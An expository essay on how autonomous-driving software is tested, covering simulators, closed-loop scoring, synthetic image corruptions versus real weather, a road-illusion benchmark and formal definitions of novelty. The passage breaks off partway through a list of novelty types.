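# Testing autonomous vehicles with realistic changes in the environment

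## How driving systems are tested

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle driven by software. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify what surrounds the vehicle, then sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Much of this software learns from examples, so developers need to know what happens when the road differs from those examples, such as when a sign is unfamiliar, cones close off a lane, or a pedestrian walks where cars drive. They can stage such changes in a simulator or on a test track and watch how the vehicle drives. They can also add noise or blur to ordinary camera images, which is cheaper. Whether tests on these images predict how a vehicle handles a changed road depends on how the driving software works and what testers measure.

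### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally split driving into four tasks. Perception turns sensor data into a description of lanes, vehicles, people and obstacles. Prediction estimates where moving objects will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. When cones close the lane ahead, for example, perception detects the cones, prediction estimates whether the car in the next lane will leave a gap, planning chooses when to merge, and control carries out the merge.

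In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a small driving pipeline with separate stages. One network labelled every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object or miscellaneous static object. A rule-based planner then switched between five modes, including road-following and a hazard stop, and a standard feedback controller controlled the wheel and pedals. Traffic cones had no label of their own, so later stages could not tell a cone from a lamp post. This loss of information is a general weakness of pipelines, although their stages are easy to inspect one by one. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with planning, and that the planner then works from a summary that lacks information the sensors captured.

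An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes getting from sensor data to driving command as a single learning task. Most such networks learn by imitation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on about 14 hours of human driving, pairing each camera image with the driver's action and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". Recent end-to-end models often keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space, but all the parts are trained together for the final driving task. It can be hard to tell which part caused a failure, which is one reason to score the driving itself.

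Cameras and LiDAR are the sensors that matter most for what follows. A camera produces a dense grid of colours but does not measure distance directly, and its output changes with the light. LiDAR sends out laser beams and returns a sparse cloud of points, each with a three-dimensional position and an intensity. Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, say that LiDAR measures depth accurately and is robust to changes in illumination. However, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, note that LiDAR alone cannot distinguish an emergency vehicle from an ordinary one.

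A simulator also holds data that no real sensor could supply, such as the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, including those out of view. Researchers call a program "privileged" if it reads this data directly. Privileged programs can produce large amounts of competent driving for a sensor-based network to copy, but their driving can be a poor example when it responds to things the network cannot sense. PDM-Lite, a rule-based privileged driver, slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden from the camera by parked cars. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted it to brake later, when the pedestrian was in plain view. Networks that learned from the adjusted driving had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, while PDM-Lite's own collision rate did not change.

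### Recorded drives and closed loops

The cheapest way to test a driving system is an open-loop test, in which the system receives sensor data recorded on a past drive and its output doesn't affect what it receives next. nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities, includes an open-loop test that scores a planner by how close its path comes to the human driver's (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). In nuPlan's closed-loop test, a controller moves the simulated car according to the planner's output, and the next observation depends on where the car ends up.

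The same mistake can have very different effects in the two tests. If perception misses a traffic cone on a recording, detection accuracy drops slightly, but the car still goes round the cone because the human driver steered round it. In a closed loop, the car may plan a path through the cone and hit it. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a related failure in TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that uses a camera and LiDAR. The car had to move into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site. It waited for a gap and pulled out correctly, but once the cones left the camera image, the model no longer planned a return to its own lane, even though the LiDAR still registered the cones, and the car often collided with oncoming traffic.

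Detection accuracy only loosely predicts how safely a system drives. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an error in one component need not affect the whole system. For example, missing a cone on the far side of the road may not change how the car drives. Correct detection does not guarantee safe driving either. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows TransFuser++ correctly detecting a vehicle across its path but still planning to drive on at full speed.

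Guan and colleagues trace the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results to several causes. A recording keeps the car in positions a competent human driver reached, so the system never has to recover from its own errors. Tests on recordings also penalize a safe path if it differs from the one the human chose. And a network can score well by extrapolating from the car's current motion and neglecting the scene. Amini and colleagues found an extreme case of this with event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. Those changes reveal how the car is already turning, so a network can match the recorded steering while ignoring the road. Such networks show no obvious problem on recordings but fail catastrophically once they control the car.

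In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, simulated vehicles can react to the car under test, but pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, because the designers found their behaviour too hard to model. Closed-loop results also depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the world. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend at least one test on real sensor recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

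### Built worlds and re-projected recordings

CARLA, the most common simulator in closed-loop driving research, builds its worlds from scratch on a video-game engine. Artists make 3D models of the buildings, vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and a program sets the weather, the light and the amount of traffic. The first version had two towns, 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and 18 combinations of weather and light. Because every object is a model at a known position, a tester can move it, replace it or add another, and the simulator logs each collision exactly. However, the scenes look synthetic, and the stock of objects is limited.

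VISTA starts from real recordings. At each step it updates the virtual car's position with a model of vehicle motion, finds the nearest recorded frame, projects it into three dimensions, and renders the scene from the car's new viewpoint. If the car drifts a metre towards the verge, it receives roughly the image a real camera would have captured there. For LiDAR, VISTA also removes points that would be hidden from the new viewpoint and samples new ones along the sensor's beam pattern. Amini and colleagues transferred networks trained in VISTA to a full-scale car without modification. However, the method works only near the recorded route, and *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) mentions obvious visual artifacts. VISTA is therefore well suited to testing recovery from a bad position on a real road, while CARLA makes it easier to add something new to the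 road.

### Scoring a drive

CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, ranks systems by driving score: the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the factor as

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

with a coefficient of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but clips a barrier and runs a red light has a penalty factor of 1 / (1 + 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.5, and so a driving score of 50.

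Success rate is stricter than driving score. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres each, a route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100. Suppose a car is tested on four routes: two that it completes without an infraction, the one just described, and one on which it stops halfway without an infraction. The scores are 100, 100, 50 and 50, so the average driving score is 75 and the success rate is 50%. If the car had instead completed the two failed routes but missed one stop sign on each, both would have scored 80. The average would have risen to 90, but the success rate would still have been 50%. The definitions of both measures also vary. Bench2Drive leaves CARLA's minimum-speed check out of its driving score, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Dosovitskiy and colleagues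 (2017) counted an episode as a success if the car reached its goal in time, even if it had collided with something on the way.

The penalty formula itself is recent. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by 0.60 for every collision with a vehicle, so that two collisions left 0.36 of it and three left 0.22. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that this exponential decay could make stopping early more profitable than driving on. The CARLA Leaderboard acknowledged that competitors had worked this out, and changed the formula in March 2025. The effect is easy to see for a car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of its route:

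| Share of route driven | Collisions | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under the old rule, this car scores highest if it stops after two-fifths of the route. Under the new one, which the organisers call linear because each infraction adds a fixed amount to the denominator, its score rises throughout the route. The organisers advise against comparing scores between the two versions. Stopping can still raise a car's score in one situation, though few people would want that incentive removed. A car that has driven 90% of a route without infractions can keep a score of 90 by stopping there, but drops to 50 if it finishes the route and hits a pedestrian on the way.

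### When the test differs from the training

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Its severity depends as much on the training as on the driving conditions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their systems in one town under four kinds of weather, then tested them in traffic in new weather and in a new town. The modular pipeline reached its goal in 77% of episodes under training conditions, 89% in new weather and 24% in the new town. The figures for the imitation-trained network were 83%, 82% and 38%. Both systems did much worse in the new town even though the routes there were shorter. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which varied in weather but came from only one town. A car can also cause a shift by drifting into positions that human drivers rarely get into, and conditions may keep changing during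 a drive (non-stationarity).

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is approved to drive in, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. These can differ from the conditions it was trained in. The nuPlan recordings, for example, exclude night driving and heavy rain, so a planner trained only on them would face a shift every night if its approved domain included night driving. Road works cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since a street can still be within the approved domain when a crew closes one of its lanes.

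Many tests contain no such shift. Gerstenecker and colleagues object that CARLA benchmarks typically reuse the objects and scenarios of the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. If every blocked lane in training has the same arrangement of cones, a network can learn to swerve when it detects that arrangement, without learning about obstacles in general, and still get full marks on a test that uses the same cones. Zimmerlin and colleagues call Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because the systems under test have already driven in its towns. Their TransFuser++ had a driving score of 84 on Bench2Drive and 5.6 on the Leaderboard's secret routes in an unseen town. Memorization cannot explain the whole gap, because Leaderboard routes are also far longer, with around 100 scenarios on each public route. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, a tester has to change one thing and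 keep everything else the same.

Testers can change either the camera image or the world in front of the sensors. A pixel perturbation adds noise, blur or compression to the recorded image and leaves the scene as it was. An environment-grounded change introduces a new object, sign, layout or behaviour into the real or simulated scene. Testers can apply either one in a closed loop. Noise on the image of an open lane does not change the right manoeuvre, but a row of cones across that lane means the car has to stop or go round.

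## What pixel perturbations measure

Most tests with altered images draw on a standard set of fifteen pixel perturbations called common corruptions, which fall into four families. Noise corruptions add random errors to the pixels. Blur corruptions imitate frosted glass or a camera that is moving, zooming or out of focus. Weather corruptions add snow, frost or fog to the image or change its brightness. Digital corruptions alter the contrast, stretch parts of the image, break it into coarse blocks or compress it as a JPEG file.

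Each corruption comes in five severity levels, so a full test runs a network on 75 altered copies of each image. The usual summary is the average score, which can hide a complete failure on one corruption. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports each network's score on its worst corruption. It tests only at severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

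These tests are popular mainly because they take little work. To test a network on real fog, someone has to wait for fog, drive through it with a camera and label the images by hand. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, point out that researchers can apply synthetic corruptions to images that already have labels. The labels stay valid because a blurred picture of a road still shows the same road in the same place. The test is also repeatable, since a short program defines each corruption and other researchers can run it on their own images.

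### Corrupted images in a closed loop

Corruption tests usually score perception on stored images, but a tester can also corrupt each camera frame while the car is driving. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, did both with their software library, PerturbationDrive. They found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and kept 32. They rejected rotations, which could turn the road upside down, and filters that repainted the scene in unrealistic textures. Zoom blur was too slow because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, and one of their simulators produces a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds. Most of the others took less than 10 milliseconds.

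The researchers set the strength of each perturbation by eye. They increased it until they could no longer make out the scene, went back one step, and divided the range up to that point into five equal levels.

They tested SegFormer, a semantic segmentation network, on stored images. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. They scored the network by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. If a network marks 100 pixels as road, the true road also has 100 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both, the IoU is 80 / 120, or about 0.67.

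For the closed-loop tests they used DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. They trained it on human driving in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. It then drove ten tracks, from straight to winding, at each of the five levels, which makes 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. These are some of the results, averaged over the five levels:

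| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Success rate, Udacity | Success rate, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Increased contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
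| Whole image shifted | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Black zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was among the most damaging perturbations for segmentation but had almost no effect on driving. Increased contrast had no effect on segmentation, yet DAVE-2 failed on nearly half of its Donkey Car drives. Segmentation and driving used different networks and different images, so we can't tell from this comparison why the results differ. The two simulators are easier to compare because DAVE-2 had the same design in both, but the perturbations still ranked very differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is because Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car moves the car directly according to the commands. DAVE-2 was also trained separately in each simulator. A success rate under snow or false colour therefore describes one trained network in one simulator, and it is risky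 to use these rates to rank dangerous conditions in general.

The kind of failure also varied. With colours swapped or inverted in Udacity, all 38 failed drives ended off the road, which suggests bad steering. With increased saturation in Donkey Car, all 27 failures were timeouts, because the car stayed on the road but drove too slowly. The zigzag lines caused no failures but made the car weave in Udacity, where a measure of sideways jitter rose from 2.8% to 17.4%.

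Averaging over the five levels also hides large differences between them. SegFormer's average IoU in synthetic fog was 0.56, but its IoU was 0.67 at the mildest level, no worse than on clean images, and 0.29 at the strongest.

Perturbed images can also serve as training data. The researchers collected new drives with perturbed images on two extra roads, trained DAVE-2 on them briefly, and tested it in weather that the Udacity simulator rendered as part of the scene. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. This is the study's best evidence that crude image edits help in more realistic conditions. However, the success rate in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, and the study has no comparison network trained on the extra roads without the perturbations. Some of the gain may therefore come from more varied roads. The largest reported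 gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark overcast sky, looks like a misprint, because the study reports only seven failures there before retraining, or about half of the drives.

### What a good score leaves untested

The argument against relying on such scores starts from the fact that a corruption normally leaves the correct manoeuvre unchanged. Lambertenghi and colleagues deliberately excluded perturbations that could change what the car should do, because a failure on those would not measure robustness. On their tracks, the correct path through a bend was the same with or without noise on the image.

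Synthetic fog and snow are partial exceptions. A careful driver who can see only 20 metres ahead slows down, so heavy fog changes the right speed even if the lane stays in the same place. But most corruption tests give no credit for slowing down. A segmentation score doesn't measure speed, and a time limit penalizes a car that is too cautious.

Many changes on real roads, such as a coned-off lane, do alter what the car should do. A temporary sign can lower the speed limit, and a pedestrian walking along the carriageway needs room. The image may be perfectly sharp in each case, but the difficulty is working out what the change means for the car's path and acting on it.

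A system scores well on a corruption test by driving the same way in the original and corrupted versions of a scene, so the test doesn't measure whether the system changes its driving when it needs to, as when a lane is coned off. A car that followed lane markings precisely and ignored everything else could get through every kind of noise and blur on an empty track, then drive straight into the first row of cones. Systems can fail to adapt even when their perception works. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive on.

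One good reply is that planning depends on perception. A car that fails to detect cones in the rain cannot steer around them, however good its planner is. A bad corruption score is therefore a warning, even if a good one is only weak evidence of safety. I find this hard to dispute, and the failed drives in PerturbationDrive support it.

The other reply is that a test can predict an ability without exercising it. If the training that makes a network robust to blur also makes it better on unfamiliar roads, developers could use the easier blur test to choose between systems. Early driving results are not encouraging. In the first CARLA experiments, the imitation-trained network handled new weather but not a new town. However, those experiments compared only a few systems, and the training data included several kinds of weather but only one town. Only experiments can show whether corruption scores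 predict anything broader, and the largest studies of this use photographs.

### Predicting accuracy on new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers name the main object in a photograph and were built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, so the tests did not involve driving. The researchers compared scores on altered images with scores on new, unaltered photographs. One important set of new photographs was ImageNetV2, which three of the researchers and another colleague had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test.

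The comparison first required separating robustness from general accuracy. Suppose classifier A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs, while classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B scores higher on the new photographs, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, while A's falls by only 5. B's small lead may just reflect its higher accuracy to begin with.

Taori and colleagues handle this with a measure they call effective robustness:

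effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the standard test

or, in symbols, ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)). Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary classifier with that standard accuracy. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line, on rescaled axes, to 78 classifiers that had no special training for robustness.

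To continue the example, suppose that ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the standard test usually score 69% on the new photographs, and those that score 90% usually score 81%. A's effective robustness is 75 − 69 = +6 points, and B's is 76 − 81 = −5 points. A is more robust than its standard accuracy would suggest, and B is less robust. A buyer who only wanted the highest score on the new photographs would still choose B, which gets slightly more of them right.

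The ordinary classifiers lay almost exactly on the fitted line on ImageNetV2. Among the remaining classifiers, which had robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to fool a particular network. Several classifiers had become much more robust to corruptions but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2's new photographs.

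Particular corruptions may still be useful. In the study, accuracy under brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked accuracy on some of the natural sets better than the average across corruptions did, but classifiers trained on those two corruptions still gained little on those sets. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

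The following year, Laugros and colleagues tested whether a better choice of corruptions would predict more about networks' performance on natural test sets. For each pair of 40 candidate corruptions, they measured how much training a network on one also protected it against the other. This gave six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial transformations. They then drew thousands of random sets of corruptions from these groups and compared 21 networks' scores on them with the same networks' scores on five natural test sets, which included sketches and objects seen from unusual viewpoints.

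Correlation was higher when the corruptions in a set were more varied. With six corruptions in a set, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two groups and 0.716 when each came from a different group. Sets with 18 corruptions, three from each group, reached 0.748. Sets that took most of their corruptions from a few groups did worse. The better of two established sets averaged 0.702. A tester therefore learns more by adding a corruption from a new group, such as a first colour distortion, than by adding a fourth kind of noise.

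These correlations are far above 0.24, and on ImageNetV2 itself the two established sets reached 0.857 and 0.920. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure. Laugros and colleagues used the plain fall in accuracy and did not subtract what a network's standard accuracy would predict. They say they checked that standard accuracies were comparable, but their networks ranged from the small ResNet-18 to the much larger ResNeXt-101, and differences in general quality can make scores on two tests correlate. The studies also used different sets of networks. The two results are compatible because corruption scores can track how well networks do on new photographs while providing little information about robustness beyond what standard accuracy predicts.

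### Real snow, fog and darkness

The strongest evidence for synthetic corruptions comes from street scenes. Agnihotri and colleagues tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. They ran each network on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They checked whether the networks that did well on one also did well on the other.

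| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each network's worst corruption score predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average corruption score did. The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions overall, but warn that some individual corruptions are not. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, reports the same pattern, with a strong correlation for snow and weak ones for brightness and fog. Both papers state that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions. Because the larger benchmark repeats the same analysis, it adds little independent support.

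The exceptions matter for driving because night and fog are common. Changing the brightness of a daytime picture does not add headlights, glare or unlit stretches of road. Synthetic fog of this kind also does not depend on distance, while real fog hides a distant car more than a near one. Newer "3D" corruptions use the depth of the scene to correct this. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested object detectors on some of these, and the detectors almost completely failed on the fog and on two kinds of motion blur. These failures are a reason to doubt good results on corruptions that ignore depth.

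Oddly, a picture of frost laid over the image predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow, which had the best correlation of all, doesn't look much like real snow either. A corruption apparently doesn't have to resemble a condition to rank networks correctly for it. This may be because many corruptions measure how good a network is in general.

Effective robustness was designed to separate robustness from clean performance, but Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, so their result could partly reflect the networks' general quality. Imagine three networks with IoU scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on clean images, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on corrupted ones, and 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 on ACDC. The corrupted and ACDC scores correlate perfectly, but the clean scores alone would have given the same ranking. The real data are less tidy, but *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*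 found that networks with better clean scores also tended to do better on their worst corruption, so some of the 0.759 correlation probably reflects general quality. How much is unknown without an analysis that controls for clean scores.

This makes the conflict with the ImageNet results smaller than it looks. Corruption scores mostly do put networks in roughly the right order for bad weather, so they are of some use to a developer choosing between two finished segmentation networks for a snowy city. But Taori and colleagues found that becoming more robust to corruptions, beyond any gain in ordinary accuracy, mostly did not bring the same benefit on new photographs. A developer deciding whether to add noise to the training data should give more weight to that finding.

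Neither the corruption tests nor ACDC included changes that would require a different manoeuvre. ACDC varies the weather and light, but doesn't systematically vary signs, lane layout or the behaviour of other road users. The networks also only label pixels, so the results don't measure driving decisions. A correlation of 0.759 on such images supports using corruption tests as an easy first check of perception in bad weather, but extending it to work zones or unexpected pedestrians would be a guess.

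### Shadows and reflections on the road

Some physical changes resemble image corruptions in that they should not alter the car's path. A fence can cast a shadow that looks like a lane marking, and a streetlight can leave a bright streak on wet asphalt. Any passing camera would record both, as it would a coned-off lane, but the real lane has not moved and the car should keep to it.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) presents LanEvil++, a benchmark of such cases. It describes a scene as a set of static objects, moving objects and conditions such as light and weather, and a camera turns this scene into an image. An environmental illusion alters the scene before the simulator renders the image, whereas a common corruption alters the finished image. A shadow made by altering the scene lies flat on the road, changes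 shape with the angle of the light, and grows in the image as the car approaches. Illusions are also local and have a misleading structure, while noise usually covers the whole image.

The benchmark has 14 types of illusion in four groups:

- Road damage covers cracks, repaired strips, tyre marks and guard rails that resemble lane lines.
- Shadows come from streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires.
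- Reflections come from the sun, streetlights and other vehicles.
- Traffic obstruction consists of pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the markings.

To choose the types of illusion, the researchers looked at American and British crash databases, large driving datasets and logs of failures in lane perception. They built 94 editable scenes in CARLA and gave each type of illusion five severity levels. They trained networks on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 images of altered scenes and matching unaltered ones.

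On average, the illusions lowered the accuracy of lane detectors by 5.27% and their F1 score, which accounts for both missed lanes and false detections, by 10.49%. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.20%. For driving models that combine vision with language and answer questions about the road, the average grade that a GPT model gave their answers fell by only 2.03%. This smaller drop doesn't establish that these models are more robust, because grading a written answer is very different from measuring the position of a lane line.

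The average losses are modest, but misreading a lane even once can cause a crash. Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop simulations with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and LMDrive, a driving model that takes instructions in words. They report that illusions led to wrong decisions and crashes. These results are more direct evidence of danger than the detection scores.

The proposed remedy for lane detectors takes the regions that a network wrongly focused on or ignored in difficult examples and blends them into other training images. It reportedly improved lane detectors by 4.23% under illusions. As with PerturbationDrive, edited images appear useful for training even where they are doubtful as a final test.

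The traffic obstruction group fits less well with the rest. A pedestrian standing on a lane line is a reason to brake and a shadow is not, but in both cases the lane-detection score measures how well the detector finds the line. A detector can therefore get full marks for tracing the line past a pedestrian, even if the car doesn't brake. Even in the other groups, a high score shows that a system ignores misleading marks on the road. Ignoring an unfamiliar line is the right response to a fence's shadow, but it is dangerous if a road crew painted the line to move the lane.

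## When a change in the environment is novel

A line that a road crew paints to move a lane may be new to one self-driving car and familiar to another whose training included road works. Some researchers define novelty as a property of the change itself, while others define it relative to the system that encounters the change. Most of them study AI in general and run their experiments in simple games, but the choice of definition also determines what can be concluded from a driving benchmark.

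### Broken assumptions

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded much of this work through SAIL-ON. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, the now-complete programme aimed to create AI systems that act appropriately in novel situations. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, by Doctor, Task and colleagues, describes the programme's focus as novelty that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as the software that drives a car.

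Explicit assumptions are easy to find. For example, the early CARLA pipeline had no label for cones, which means its designers assumed that later stages would never need one. Implicit assumptions are harder to find because they aren't written in the code. If a network learned from drives in which pedestrians always kept to the pavement, it may act as if they always will. A tester can guess this from the training data, but has to put a pedestrian on the road to confirm it. The definition therefore helps testers design tests, but it is a poor way to decide in advance whether a test is novel.

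A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels. The driving examples in this table are new illustrations and do not come from SAIL-ON.

| Level | What is new | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | A type of roadside barrier that the car has never met |
| 2. Agents | Things that act on goals | A delivery robot that travels in the traffic lane |
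| 3. Actions | Another agent's behaviour | A van reverses along the lane towards the car |
| 4. Relations | A fixed relationship between things | A stop sign stands on the far side of the junction |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things at once | Drivers from two lanes take turns to enter one |
| 6. Rules | A constraint on everyone | Traffic drives on the left instead of the right |
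| 7. Goals | Another agent's objective | A driver tries to block the car instead of passing it |
| 8. Events | Changes that nobody directly chose to cause | A burst pipe floods an underpass |

The level numbers do not rank difficulty, which SAIL-ON's teams graded separately as easy, medium or hard. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) keep the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons, though they say the higher levels may require a more sophisticated model of the world. Their version of the list calls level 6 "environments" and includes changes in temperature, wind and light. City-wide fog fits easily under "environments" but awkwardly under "rules", so anyone who reports benchmark results by level should state which version they used.

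### Changes to the environment itself

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) treats novelty as a transformation of the environment. He describes an environment by its space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. On a road, for example, removing the hard shoulder would transform space, and introducing a new type of vehicle would change structure. Hailstorms, one of Langley's own examples, add a process. Changing a norm that other drivers follow, such as halting at red lights, would alter a constraint.

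Langley is interested in changes that arrive suddenly and without warning, make the agent perform worse, and leave it little time to learn. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, adds that developers who train systems such as self-driving cars on very large data sets rely on the environment not changing in important ways. Whether a change is novel does not depend on whether it arrives during a drive, since a car can meet an unfamiliar layout at the start of its route.

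Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, a test environment based on a grid of cells, write a transformation as a function:

v: E → E′

The transformation v turns the original environment E into the altered environment E′. If E is a two-lane street and v places a row of cones across the right-hand lane, E′ is the same street with that lane closed. In NovelGym, v can change the layout, the things in the environment and their properties, the available actions, or the effects or costs of those actions. Testers can also apply one transformation after another. If v₁ adds the cones and v₂ makes the road slippery, v₂(v₁(E)) is a slippery street with a closed lane.

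Molineaux and colleagues divide transformations into two kinds. An R-transformation changes how the environment works, such as when ice doubles a car's stopping distance. A T-transformation changes the process that generates test scenarios, including how often things appear and how the test measures performance. Placing cones on one route in five instead of one in fifty would be a T-transformation.

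Molineaux and colleagues give a practical argument for defining novelty without reference to the agent. If novelty depends on experience, two agents can face the same novelty only if their experience is identical, which is almost never true of two driving systems from different developers. If novelty is defined as a transformation of the environment, both systems can be tested on the same altered street. To keep trivial changes out of the object level, Molineaux and colleagues exclude new examples of a known type and require a new type or property to affect either how the environment works or how the test measures performance. Under these rules, a new kind of barrier that stops cars is a novel object, but another familiar cone is not.

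The weakness of this approach is that the function v contains no information about training. Coning off a lane is the same transformation whether a developer has recorded thousands of road works or none. Molineaux and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal language cannot describe changes in what an agent can observe, such as the loss of a GPS signal. The language cannot describe mud on a camera lens for the same reason.

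Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) raise a more general objection in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They argue that anyone who lists possible worlds and the transformations between them has, by definition, described a closed world, so no such list can cover all novelty. This seems right, but it is less damaging to a benchmark than to a theory, because every benchmark has a finite set of tests. The objection does limit what a good score means, since a car that passes every listed transformation may still fail on one that nobody thought to list.

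### Distance from past experience

Boult and colleagues avoid the need for a list by defining a test that anyone can apply to a given situation. It compares the new state of the world, w*, with every state w that the agent has experienced:

w* is novel if min D(w, w*) > δ

D measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, "min" selects the most similar past state, and δ is the largest difference the tester is willing to overlook. Suppose D is the difference, in metres, between how far from the kerb two rows of cones end. In a car's training drives, the rows ended 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres from the kerb. A new row that ends 1.8 metres from the kerb differs from its closest match by 0.9 metres, so it is novel if δ is 0.5 but not if δ is 1.

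The researchers use this idea to define three kinds of novelty. A world novelty is unlike anything the agent has experienced in the world itself. An observation novelty is unlike anything the agent's sensors have delivered. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its internal states, or matches it to a special state reserved for novel inputs. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) later added a measure of dissimilarity for the agent also, which can draw on the agent's whole history.

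The three can come apart, and the 2020 framework has names for the mismatches:

- In an ignored novelty, the world or the observation is new but the agent does not register it. A car that confidently classifies an unfamiliar barrier as a parked van is an example.
- In an imperceptible novelty, the world is new but the observations are not. Black ice on a road that looks merely wet may be imperceptible to a camera.
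- In a faux novelty, the world is familiar but the observation or the agent's reaction to it is new.

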